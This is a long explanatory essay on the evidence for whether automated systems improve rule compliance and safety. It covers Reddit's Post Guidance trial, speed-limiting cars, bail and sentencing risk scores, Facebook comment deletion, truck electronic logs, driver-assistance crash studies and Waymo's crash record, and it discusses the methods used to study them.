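Reddit is a discussion site made up of communities whose volunteer moderators write their own rules. Many communities use AutoModerator, a program that removes or flags posts after users submit them. In 2023 Reddit tested a feature called Post Guidance, which checks a post while the user is still writing it. Moderators specify a pattern of text that must or must not appear. In r/AskReddit, for example, every title must end with a question mark. If the draft breaks the rule, the feature shows the user a message, and moderators can also have it block the post until the user fixes it.

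In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2025) randomly gave the Post Guidance feature to half of 97,616 users who began a post in one of 33 communities, and followed each user for 28 days. Two of the four authors worked at Reddit.

| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 48,793 | 48,823 | |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 | −5.7% |
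| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 | −13.0% |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 | +5.8% |
| Share of submitted posts removed | 56.5% | 47.3% | |

Users with Post Guidance submitted fewer posts, but an estimated 5.8% more posts survived. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 11.2%. Removals, calculated by subtracting surviving posts from submitted ones, were 27% lower, at about 22,000 with the feature and 30,200 without it. Judging by removals, total violations were lower both because users submitted fewer posts and because a smaller share of those posts broke a rule.

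Deleting a post deals with a violation that has already happened. Other users may have seen the post, and a moderator may have to review it. The author may never learn that it was deleted, or why. A warning during drafting gives an author who didn't know the rule a chance to comply with it. The number of removals will rise as a deletion tool improves but fall as a prevention tool does, so it can't be read the same way for both.

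Removals are still only a proxy for violations. AutoModerator removed 34.9% fewer posts and comments from users with Post Guidance, partly because moderators often give both tools similar rules. Once Post Guidance has forced a user to change a banned word, AutoModerator no longer detects it, even if the user has only put a full stop in the middle of the word. Removals by human moderators, who are harder to fool this way, did not fall significantly.

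Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for such evasion by comparing only users who had submitted at least one post. Among them, those with Post Guidance had 17.7% more removals by moderators. The researchers take this as a sign that some people used the messages to learn how to get around the rules. That may be right, but restricting the comparison this way means the two groups may no longer be alike, despite the randomisation. Post Guidance put some people off posting, so those who still submitted something may have been more determined than users in the other group. The researchers acknowledge that this could bias the result.

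The trial randomised users in communities whose moderators had volunteered or accepted an invitation to take part. Reddit employees helped some of these moderators improve their rules. The feature had a larger effect in communities with more than seven rules and in those that had relied heavily on AutoModerator, although such communities may have differed in other ways. It worked about equally well for newcomers and regulars. The trial covered only the desktop site. It counted only what users did in the community where they enrolled, so it would have missed a banned post that someone submitted elsewhere instead.

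The two groups also posted in the same communities. Posts by users with Post Guidance drew 28.6% more comments and 36.1% more upvotes, but they were competing for attention with posts by users without it. That advantage would probably shrink if everyone had the feature.

### Cars that hold drivers to the limit

Intelligent speed assistance compares a car's speed with the local limit, which it gets from a digital map or a camera that reads road signs. IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* distinguishes advisory systems, which warn the driver, from active ones, which make the accelerator harder to press or limit the engine's power.

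*Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) describes a set of trials that the British government funded in and around Leeds and Leicestershire. Each driver used a car with a speed-limiting system for six months. The system held back the throttle near the limit and applied the brakes if the car went more than 2% over. It was off for the first 28 days, on for the next 112, and off again for the last 28. The driver could override it by pressing a button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor, and it switched itself back on once the car's speed fell below the limit.

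These trials were not randomised, because everyone got the system in the same order. The researchers compared each driver's behaviour in different months, which controls for lasting differences between drivers but not for anything that changes with time, such as the season or growing familiarity with the car. The final month helps because a steady trend can't explain speeding that falls when the system goes on and returns when it goes off.

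That is roughly what happened among the 79 drivers in the analysis:

| Speed limit | Distance above the limit, before | With the system on | After switch-off | Distance with the system overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| 40 mph | 28.4% | 23.9% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| 50 mph | 27.8% | 24.1% | 28.7% | 7.0% |
| 70 mph | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% | 16.3% |

The reductions while the system was on were statistically significant on four kinds of road. There was no significant change on 60 mph roads, where bends and traffic already kept most drivers below the limit, or on 20 mph roads, for which there was little data.

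Lai and colleagues write that the system "effectively minimised" speeding, but drivers still exceeded the limit for 35% of their distance on 30 mph roads. Much of this speeding occurred because the engineers allowed some tolerance so that cars could reach the limit uphill, which let them go slightly over it on flat or downhill roads. Drivers overrode the system for only 8% of their distance on 30 mph roads, so overriding can account for less than a quarter of the speeding there. On 70 mph roads, it could account for about two thirds.

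The system did more to reduce fast speeding. On 30 mph roads, the speed that drivers stayed below for 85% of their distance fell from 34.7 to 32.2 mph. In a compliance rate, 31 mph and 45 mph count as the same violation, so the rate misses much of this improvement.

Drivers who had said they intended to speed overrode the system more than others, as did men and younger drivers. Lai and colleagues conclude that those who need the system most tend to use it least. Drivers also overrode the system more as they covered more distance with it on, and the researchers found no consistent point at which this levelled off. A trial lasting a few weeks would have missed some of this increase and made the system look more effective than it was.

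The improvement did not last after the system was switched off. In the final month, the drivers sped about as much as they had in the first. Yet in questionnaires they said they intended to speed less than they had before the trial, and they reported fewer driving violations even after the system was off. Without the cars' records, the researchers might have concluded that the system had taught people to keep to the limit.

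The drivers were volunteers who knew in all three phases that the cars recorded their speed. This knowledge is therefore more likely to have lowered their speeds throughout than to have caused the difference between phases. The researchers excluded people with drink-driving convictions or more than two recent accidents, who might have responded differently.

### Speed assistance in ordinary use

The European Union has required speed assistance on all newly registered vehicles since July 2024, according to FIA European Bureau's *Assessment of ADAS and DCAS* (2026). The rule puts the equipment in cars whose buyers never asked for it, but doesn't require drivers to use it. In Highways News' *New car speed limiter demanded by EU cannot be turned off permanently*, the AA, a British motoring organisation, describes an advisory system that beeps and flashes and that the driver can switch off, though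 not permanently, according to the headline.

Faulty information gives drivers a reason to turn off intelligent speed assist. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety body, found weaknesses in the systems when it tested them on real roads. The cars had already been through Euro NCAP's safety ratings, which include a 60-mile drive and track tests. Thatcham worries that drivers who see the wrong limit will stop trusting the system and turn it off, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

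In a German survey of more than 500 truck drivers, 59% said they did not keep their assistance systems on all the time, and nearly one in five said they often switched them off (ETSC, *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey*, 2026). Drivers most commonly switched off lane-keeping assistance, followed by speed assistance. The answers cover trucks and several kinds of system, and they don't show how fast anyone drove. The British trials are a reason for caution about drivers' self-reports, although people seem more likely to understate this behaviour than to exaggerate it.

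Results from vehicle fleets are more encouraging. Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, studied 13 fleets that use active systems and found that speeding and related violations fell. These organisations chose the technology partly to improve safety and partly to save money, so they may have tightened supervision at the same time. Employers can also check whether drivers override the system, which nobody does for private motorists. In the British trials, where employers did not police the system's use, people driving for work overrode it less than private motorists on 30 mph roads but more on 70 mph roads.

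### Whether it matters how easily people can ignore the system

Judges in Dane County were free to disregard the PSA, and it changed few of their decisions. British drivers had to press a button or floor the pedal to override their system, and most of the time they didn't. Some of Reddit's rules blocked a post until the user changed it. At first sight, the harder a system is to ignore, the more it improves compliance.

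The best support for this comes from comparing versions of the same technology. In *Science behind ISA*, Carsten (2016) estimated that advisory speed assistance would reduce injury crashes by 2.7% in the cars that had it, and that an active system, which drivers could override, would reduce them by 12%. Both figures are modelled from earlier research into how speed affects crash risk, and they concern crashes, not violations. But the large gap between them suggests that an EU rule satisfied by beeps and flashes will achieve much less than the British trials did.

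The Dane County result has a different explanation. If judges had always followed the PSA, they would have demanded more needless bail, and bail would have changed the behaviour of about one defendant in twenty. Making the recommendation binding would have made judges follow the formula more often without making defendants much more likely to come to court. Unlike a speed limiter, which acts directly on the violation, a risk score works only if it changes the judge's decision and that decision changes what the defendant does.

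Blocking people also encourages them to look for a way around the block, as Reddit users may have been doing when they altered banned words. That trial tested the feature as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of a message from that of a block. Being able to override a system is also useful when the system is wrong, for example when a car misreads a 70 mph sign as 30 and the driver needs to speed up.

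Comparing the three systems can't isolate the effect of letting people override them, because the systems differ in too many other ways. A trial in cars could isolate it by randomly assigning drivers a warning, a limiter they can override or one they can't, with the same map of speed limits in every car.

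## Natural experiments: new laws, mandates and score cut-offs

Governments and companies seldom assign new systems at random. They pass a law that takes effect everywhere on one date, or they set a score above which the software acts. Researchers can learn a lot from these dates and cut-offs, but they have to make assumptions that a randomised trial would not require.

Suppose a state gives its judges a risk score and the share of defendants who miss court falls from 10% to 7% (invented figures). In a before-and-after comparison, the score's estimated effect is three percentage points, which is right only if the share would otherwise have stayed at 10%. A long run of earlier data helps rule out a slow trend, which couldn't explain a sudden drop in the month the score was introduced. But it can't separate the score's effect from that of anything else that changed that month, and a reform bill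 often changes several things at once.

Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group that didn't get the score. If missed court dates in a neighbouring state fell from 9% to 7% over the same period, the researcher subtracts those two points from the three-point drop in the state with the score and attributes the remaining point to the score. The two states can start at different levels, but the researcher has to assume that their rates would have changed by the same amount without the score, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Earlier data can show whether the rates used to move together, but not whether they would have continued to.

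Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. For example, judges might get a recommendation to demand bail at 14 points but not at 13. Defendants with these two scores are nearly identical, so a sudden difference in the judges' decisions probably comes from the recommendation. The researcher has to assume that nothing else changes abruptly at 14 points and that nobody can manipulate a score to move it across the cut-off. The result describes people near the cut-off and may be wrong for those with 2 points or 22.

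### Kentucky's bail law

Kentucky's courts had used some form of bail score since the 1970s, though not consistently. House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, required judges to consider the score and made release without money bail the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from the default by giving a reason, which could be as brief as saying "flight risk" to a court officer over the phone. Departures made this way weren't violations of the law, but they do show how far judges followed the legislature's preference.

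In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by the economist and law professor Megan Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared as judges, Stevenson said, "were going back to their prior ways."

The number of people leaving jail changed much less. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, found that the release rate rose four points, from 63% to 67%, then fell below its old level within a couple of years. If judges had always followed the default, releases of low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points. Many of the defendants who no longer had to post bail would probably have paid it and gone home anyway, which would help to explain why the release rate rose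 by only four points when the other measure changed by 13. The median judge released 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but some released more than 70% and others almost none.

Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* also found that missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial increased after the law. Some increase was likely even if released defendants behaved as before, since people in jail can't miss court. But the result was worse than in Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation for New York, where letting an algorithm make the decisions could cut jailing without increasing missed court dates.

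Stevenson compared Kentucky with its own past. The jump in June 2011 was so abrupt that the law very probably caused it. The later decline is harder to interpret because it took more than four years, and Kentucky changed its scoring method during that time, in mid-2013. Judges may have gradually returned to their old habits, but the new scoring method or a different mix of arrests could also have contributed.

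### The effect of a recommendation

The Kentucky law pressed judges to use the score and also gave them a recommended decision. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimated the effect of the recommendation alone.

Kentucky's score was a checklist worth up to 24 points, mostly for criminal history. Court officers told the judge only whether the defendant was low risk (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). They could give judges this information before and after June 2011, and the checklist stayed the same from March 2011 to mid-2013. Only the recommendation was new in June 2011, and it applied only to defendants who scored below 14.

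High-risk defendants therefore served as the comparison group. Across about 131,000 bail decisions, the share of defendants who avoided money bail rose 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk defendants, from a starting level of 31%. Albright had only three months of data from before the law, which is a short period for checking parallel trends, but the high-risk group showed no similar rise when the law took effect.

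Albright then compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off. After the law, those just below 14 points were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above. The recommendation changed at that line, but so did the label the judge heard, from "moderate" to "high". About 40% of defendants just below the line had a prior felony conviction, compared with 60% just above it. A simple regression discontinuity would have attributed the effect of all three differences to the recommendation. The differences in label and convictions had also existed before the law, when the gap in avoiding money bail was 6.1 points, so Albright subtracted that earlier gap from the later one.

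| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate/high, where the recommendation stopped | 6.1 points | 13.7 points | 7.6 points |
| Low/moderate, with the same recommendation on both sides | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 1.6 points |

Some judges may not have discussed the risk level until the law made them, so part of the 7.6 points may be the effect of hearing it. The lower cut-off, between low and moderate risk, provides a check. If every judge had always used the levels, the gap there should have been the same before and after the law. It grew slightly, from 6.7 points to 8.3, which suggests that judges had used the levels in about 81% of cases before the law. Correcting for this reduces the effect of the recommendation from 7.6 points to 6.2, which is still large given that only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail.

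Most judges already knew the defendant's risk level, so the recommendation gave them little new information. It had a similar effect even on people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low risk. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a violent crime. The results fit this explanation, although court records don't show a judge's motives.

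The recommendation also created a racial gap. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores avoided money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were ten percentage points more likely to avoid it. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants.

The rule was the same for everyone, but it increased racial inequality, mostly because judges in some places followed it more than judges in others. When Albright allowed each judge a separate response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a 10-percentage-point higher share of Black defendants responded about four points less to the recommendation. If every judge had followed it, differences in risk scores would have left Black defendants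 3.3 points less likely to avoid money bail, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's legislature wanted to free prison beds for violent offenders by diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders to lighter punishment. From July 2002, courts across the state scored people facing jail or prison for drug, larceny or fraud offences. If the score was low enough, an official ticked a box on the judge's cover sheet to recommend probation or, for someone facing prison, possibly a shorter jail term.

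In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that offenders who scored just low enough to get the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

Stevenson and Doleac also used difference-in-differences to compare offenders eligible for the score with those who were not, before and after 2002. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders in Virginia did not change, because judges became more lenient with people who had low scores and harsher with those who had high ones, and the two changes cancelled out. A study of the cut-off alone might have suggested that the score reduced incarceration, because a regression discontinuity measures the difference between the groups on either side of the cut-off without showing whether one went up or the other went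 down.

The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, although locking up riskier people instead of safer ones could still have reduced it. Part of the reason is that judges were lenient toward young offenders, whose age raised their risk scores. Young offenders' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, but would have risen by 15 if judges had followed the score completely. Reoffending is also hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, the researchers' own predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

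Virginia judges appeared to use the score less as the years passed, as in Kentucky. *Judging Risk* also found that its use varied greatly from judge to judge. The state's official figures would not have shown this, because Virginia counts a sentence as compliant if it falls within the range its guidelines recommend, and the score widened that range to allow lighter punishment. A judge who ignored the score and imposed the usual jail term therefore still complied.

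The score for sex offenders could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, and offenders just above a cut-off did get longer sentences than those just below. Yet sentences for rape fell overall after the score came into use. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from blame for leniency. Albright makes a similar argument about Kentucky.

The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable reduction in incarceration. Strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. New Jersey's jail population, by contrast, fell sharply after the state adopted a risk score, but the score was part of a much broader bail reform. The governor also appoints New Jersey's judges, and two successive governors had championed the reform. A before-and-after comparison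 can't show how much of the fall was due to the score.

### Deleted comments on Facebook

Facebook's software scores each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the company's rule against violence and incitement. It hides a comment that scores above one cut-off, so readers see it only if they ask for all comments. It deletes a comment that scores above a higher cut-off and warns the author.

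Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used these cut-offs to test whether deletion changes what people write next. They studied 412 million English-language comments that US adults posted between June and August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta, Facebook's owner. Because the cut-offs already separated very similar comments, the study didn't need a randomised trial, which would have meant deliberately leaving some threats online.

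The separation wasn't perfect. Other users could report a comment that scored below the line, and other systems could exempt one that scored above it. The cut-off therefore changed the chance of deletion without making it certain, and for this reason statisticians call the design a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity. The researchers divided one jump by another:

effect of a deletion = jump in later violations at the cut-off ÷ jump in the chance of deletion at the cut-off

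Suppose Facebook deletes 20% of comments just below the cut-off and 70% of those just above it, and the commenters later commit an average of 0.30 and 0.25 violations, respectively. (These figures are also invented.) Crossing the cut-off raises the deletion rate by 50 percentage points and lowers later violations by 0.05 per commenter. Each deletion caused by the cut-off therefore prevents 0.05 divided by 0.5, or 0.10, violations on average.

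The researchers counted violations as later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, and followed both the thread and the author:

| What happened next | Average just below the cut-off | Estimated effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in short threads | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| Violations in short threads | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Comments by first-time offenders, 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
| Violations by first-time offenders, 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |

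In threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time of the deletion, violations fell by more than half. Much of this drop came from people writing about half as many comments. Violations per 100 comments also fell, from roughly 5.4 to 3.8, although the estimates behind these figures are imprecise.

Most of the improvement remained when the researchers left out the person whose comment was deleted. Facebook doesn't show other users that it has deleted anything, so the punishment can't have deterred them. More likely, they wrote fewer angry replies because they never saw the threatening comment.

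The researchers found no significant effect in threads that already had more than 20 comments. They suggest that people in a long thread are less likely to see any one comment, so deleting it changes less. But deletion may work in long threads too. The study had about 50,000 of them, compared with 190,000 short ones, and the estimate for long threads is too uncertain to rule out a fall of three violations per thread, which would be larger than the fall in short threads.

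First-time offenders soon went back to commenting about as much as before, but their violations stayed lower. They had 0.12 fewer violations over the first seven days and 0.19 fewer over 28 days. The two figures come from different samples, but they suggest that most of the benefit came in the first week. As with Reddit's Post Guidance, some users may have learned to word threats so that the software missed them, which would look like compliance in these data.

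The results apply to borderline comments near the deletion cut-off. Deleting an explicit death threat might do more to calm a thread, or its author might be harder to deter. If Facebook lowered the cut-off, it would start deleting milder comments, whose authors might think the decision unfair and react badly. Comments just below the line were also usually hidden, so the study compares deletion with hiding and may understate the effect of deletion compared with doing nothing. Hiding had no significant effect at its own, lower cut-off, but it might have one on worse comments. The design also cannot measure the filter's effect on people who never post a threat because they know it exists, since that effect is the same on both sides of the line.

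### Facebook groups that chose to screen posts

Researchers have no cut-off to rely on when users choose a tool for themselves. *Post Approvals in Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) covers 233,402 Facebook groups, 8,767 of which turned on a setting that automatically holds each post until a group leader decides whether to approve it.

Groups tended to adopt the setting when trouble was increasing. In the four weeks beforehand, they grew faster than other groups, and their members reported increasing numbers of posts, with a sharp spike just before the change. This makes a before-and-after comparison unreliable, because a sudden burst of trouble often dies down by itself. If an argument doubled reports in the week before the change and then ended, the setting would appear to have halved them.

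The researchers therefore matched each adopting group with one that had a similar record over the previous four weeks but did not change its settings. The adopting groups then had fewer posts, and members reported a smaller share of those posts. But matching can't account for a leader's unrecorded decision to take the rules more seriously, and groups that adopted the setting also tended to appoint more leaders.

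The fall in reports doesn't show that members tried to post less banned material, because members can only report posts they see, and leaders had already rejected some of the worst ones. The study of deleted comments comes closer to measuring a change in people's behaviour, though only for borderline comments.

### Electronic logs in trucks

US law limits how many hours a truck driver can work. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, the federal government has required nearly all semi-trucks to carry an electronic device that logs the hours and is difficult to manipulate. In 2015 the Department of Transportation forecast that such a mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

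Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, studied the mandate's effects using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers compared eight of these companies with smaller ones, most of which had waited until the law required the devices.

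Among companies with a single truck, violations of the hours rules fell by 43%, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. The true improvement may have been greater, because the devices make violations harder to hide and inspectors probably caught a larger share of those that remained. Small companies still broke the rules more often than large ones.

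But in a clear case of displacement, the same single-truck companies had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. The researchers' explanation is that drivers earn more by covering more miles, so once they could no longer stretch their hours, they drove faster and more aggressively within them.

The two percentages can't be combined without knowing how many violations of each kind there were, and total violations may well have fallen. The violations also differ in how dangerous they are. Earlier research found that unsafe driving was much more strongly linked to fatal truck crashes than fatigue was. Crashes among small companies did not fall after the mandate, and may have risen. The crash forecasts for driver assistance described earlier have the same weakness, because their formula has no term for drivers who respond to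 a safety device by taking a different risk.

The comparison is valid only if large and small companies would have followed parallel trends without the devices. A rush of orders that put more pressure on single-truck owners than on big fleets could have made the owners speed more anyway. Displacement from hours violations to speeding explains both the owners' extra speeding and the steep fall in their hours violations at the same time, whereas a rush of orders would not easily explain the fall, since busy drivers have more reason to work too long.

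Federal regulators only began enforcing the mandate on 1 April 2018, and the government can't confirm whether the mandate has made roads safer, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*. The study's data end five months after enforcement began, so they can't show whether drivers kept speeding once they and their customers had got used to the new schedules.

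## Crash, claim and violation rates of automated and ordinary cars

Carmakers usually sell driver assistance as an option, and drivers often decide when to switch it on, so researchers seldom have a mandate or cut-off that determines which cars use it. They compare police crash reports or insurance claims for cars with and without a feature. Both are proxies for rule compliance.

### Automatic emergency braking

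Automatic emergency braking warns the driver of an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react. Mueller, in *Advanced driver assistance*, cites a 2017 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which found that automatic braking cut the rate of rear-end crashes in half. A warning without braking cut the rate by 27%. Rear-end crashes with injuries fell by more than rear-end crashes in general, probably because a car that brakes too late to avoid a collision still hits at a lower speed. Systems that recognise pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%.

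The early forecasts for emergency braking have largely held up. Cars equipped with it have achieved about half of the maximum crash reduction that Jermakian calculated in 2011. Braking did much better than a warning, which would be hard to explain even if the buyers who chose braking were more careful than others. Researchers have also found similar reductions for large trucks, which people buy for different reasons.

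Emergency braking also requires little from the driver. Researchers who checked more than 2,000 cars that owners had brought to dealers in 2023 found it switched on in 93% of them.

Insurance claims show a smaller benefit than police-reported crashes do. Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and collision warning had 49% fewer police-reported rear-end crashes than those without, but only 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles (IIHS, 2024). The difference in claims is smaller because they include scrapes in car parks and many other accidents that the system can't prevent.

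By 2026, carmakers had completed a voluntary pledge to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all new American cars and light trucks. A federal rule would require more capable systems from September 2029, but the regulator, NHTSA, wants to delay it until 2031.

### Partial automation in Nissans and BMWs

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead, with lane centring, which steers. There was a plausible case that it would prevent crashes, because drivers using adaptive cruise control tailgate less and change lanes less often. (They may also set it above the speed limit.)

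The first results were promising. HLDI's *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) examined claims for 2017 and 2018 Rogues. HLDI, the Highway Loss Data Institute, is the sister organisation of IIHS and analyses insurance data. It estimated the effect of ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, after allowing for the car's other safety features and for the driver's age, sex and marital status, among other things:

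| Type of claim | Change in claims with ProPILOT |
|---|---|
| Damage to the insured car | −1.1% |
| Damage to other people's property | −11.9% |
| Injuries to people outside the insured car | −43.0% |
| Medical payments for people in the insured car | −30.2% |
| Personal injury protection, in no-fault states | −27.8% |

HLDI concluded that "early evidence" indicated ProPILOT was preventing crashes. But only the last figure in the table was statistically significant. If a feature had no effect, five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result 23% of the time. Cars with ProPILOT also made up just 2% of the data, about 9,000 of 462,000 insured vehicle-years.

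HLDI found the result puzzling. Adaptive cruise control without steering had not reduced claims in these cars, so lane centring would have to account for the whole improvement. But earlier systems that warned drivers or nudged them back into their lane had not consistently reduced claims either. HLDI suggested that ProPILOT might lead drivers to use cruise control more, and called for further research.

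HLDI analyzed the Rogue again in 2021, adding 2019 models, and no longer found the extra benefit. Emergency braking still reduced claims, but neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT reduced them further. Among BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, cars with emergency braking and a warning had 13% fewer claims for damage to others' property, and cars that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. BMW's partial automation, Driving Assistant Plus, did not significantly reduce claims further.

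Claims data could still have hidden a real benefit. They don't record the type of road, and partial automation is mainly for motorways, where a small share of claims arise. Cicchino therefore went to police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states between 2013 and 2022, and counted only the rear-end and lane-departure crashes that the system might prevent. For the Rogue, the reductions compared with cars that had no crash avoidance features were:

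| Equipment | Fewer rear-end crashes |
|---|---|
| Warning and emergency braking | 49% |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% |
| ProPILOT | 62% |

Cars with automatic braking alone had 49% fewer crashes than unequipped cars, and cars with ProPILOT had 62% fewer. ProPILOT cars therefore had about a quarter fewer crashes than cars with braking alone. For lane-departure crashes, ProPILOT combined with lane departure prevention was associated with a 44% reduction, while lane departure prevention alone had no significant effect.

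If ProPILOT caused these differences, they should be largest where drivers use it. But the gap in crashes between these cars and those with emergency braking alone was wider on slow roads than on limited-access roads, both for rear-end crashes (43% against 26%) and for lane-departure crashes (31% against 25%). Below 37 mph, ProPILOT steers only when there is another vehicle to follow, so it could have done little on many residential streets.

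The slow roads are a check on the whole comparison. Whatever reduced crashes there probably also affected the same cars on the motorway, and it could account for all of the 26%.

Better headlights may explain part of the difference, but not all of it. IIHS rated the headlights on Rogues of those years poor unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better ones. The gap in lane-departure crashes grew to 43% on limited-access roads in the dark, as one would expect if headlights mattered. But IIHS has found that better-rated headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, too little to explain a 43% gap in rear-end crashes on slow roads. The buyers, or other equipment on their cars, probably differed as well.

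Cicchino found no significant effect of partial automation on lane-departure crashes in the BMWs on either kind of road. Rear-end crashes couldn't be used because the BMWs with partial automation also had a more advanced emergency braking system.

The studies give no good reason to credit partial automation with preventing crashes, but they don't rule out a modest benefit on motorways. Neither institute knew whether the system was on at the time of any crash, and newer systems may work better than those of 2013 to 2019. The evidence is therefore weaker than David Harkey, the president of IIHS, implied when he compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats". Still, any benefit on motorways could not be very large, since IIHS has estimated that eliminating every crash on US interstates would reduce road deaths by 17% and injuries by 9%.

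### How the mix of roads can mislead

Cicchino could at least compare cars on the same kind of road. In their publicity, carmakers have used the cruder method of comparing crashes per mile with the system on and off. Drivers use partial automation mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than town streets, so the two sets of miles come from different kinds of road.

Suppose that assistance makes driving 10% more dangerous everywhere, and that drivers use it mainly on motorways (all the figures are invented):

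| | Assisted | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles on motorways | 90% | 30% |
| Crashes per million miles on motorways | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Crashes per million miles in town | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Crashes per million miles overall | 1.43 | 3.10 |

The overall rates are averages weighted by the share of miles:

assisted = (0.9 × 1.1) + (0.1 × 4.4) = 1.43

manual = (0.3 × 1.0) + (0.7 × 4.0) = 3.10

Assisted driving appears 54% safer overall, even though its crash rate is 10% higher on both kinds of road, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. A fair comparison applies the same mix of roads to both groups. If assisted cars did 30% of their miles on motorways, as manual drivers do, their overall rate would be (0.3 × 1.1) + (0.7 × 4.4) = 3.41, which is 10% above the manual rate of 3.10. This calculation needs crashes and miles for each type of road, and companies seldom publish both.

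For years Tesla's safety reports have given the number of miles its cars travel per crash with and without Autopilot, its partial automation system. The Autopilot figure is much better, but drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted Tesla's numbers for the type of road and then for the age of the drivers. Most of Autopilot's advantage disappeared with the first adjustment, and none remained after the second. Goodall's analysis shows that Tesla's figures are not evidence that Autopilot is safe, but it doesn't establish that Autopilot is dangerous, because he had to estimate the mix of roads from other sources.

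Insurance claims avoid this problem because they cover all of a car's driving. A 2017 HLDI study of the Tesla Model S, summarised in the Nissan bulletin, compared claims before and after a software update added Autopilot. Claims for damage to the insured car fell by 13%, and no other type of claim changed significantly. But Autopilot arrived together with other features, including one for avoiding side collisions, and HLDI couldn't tell which cars had installed the update.

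### Waymo's crash record

A robotaxi drives itself for the whole trip, so nobody has to establish whether the system was on. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is still difficult, because people leave many of their crashes unreported, while robotaxi companies have had to report almost every incident. The federal reports include, for example, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

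Waymo publishes the largest comparison. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

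The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same cities. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched it to Waymo's driving by vehicle type, road type and location, which removes much of the bias from comparing cars driven on different kinds of roads. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location matters a great deal, since the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

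Waymo raises the injury benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. That estimate is national and may be wrong for these cities. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not make this adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

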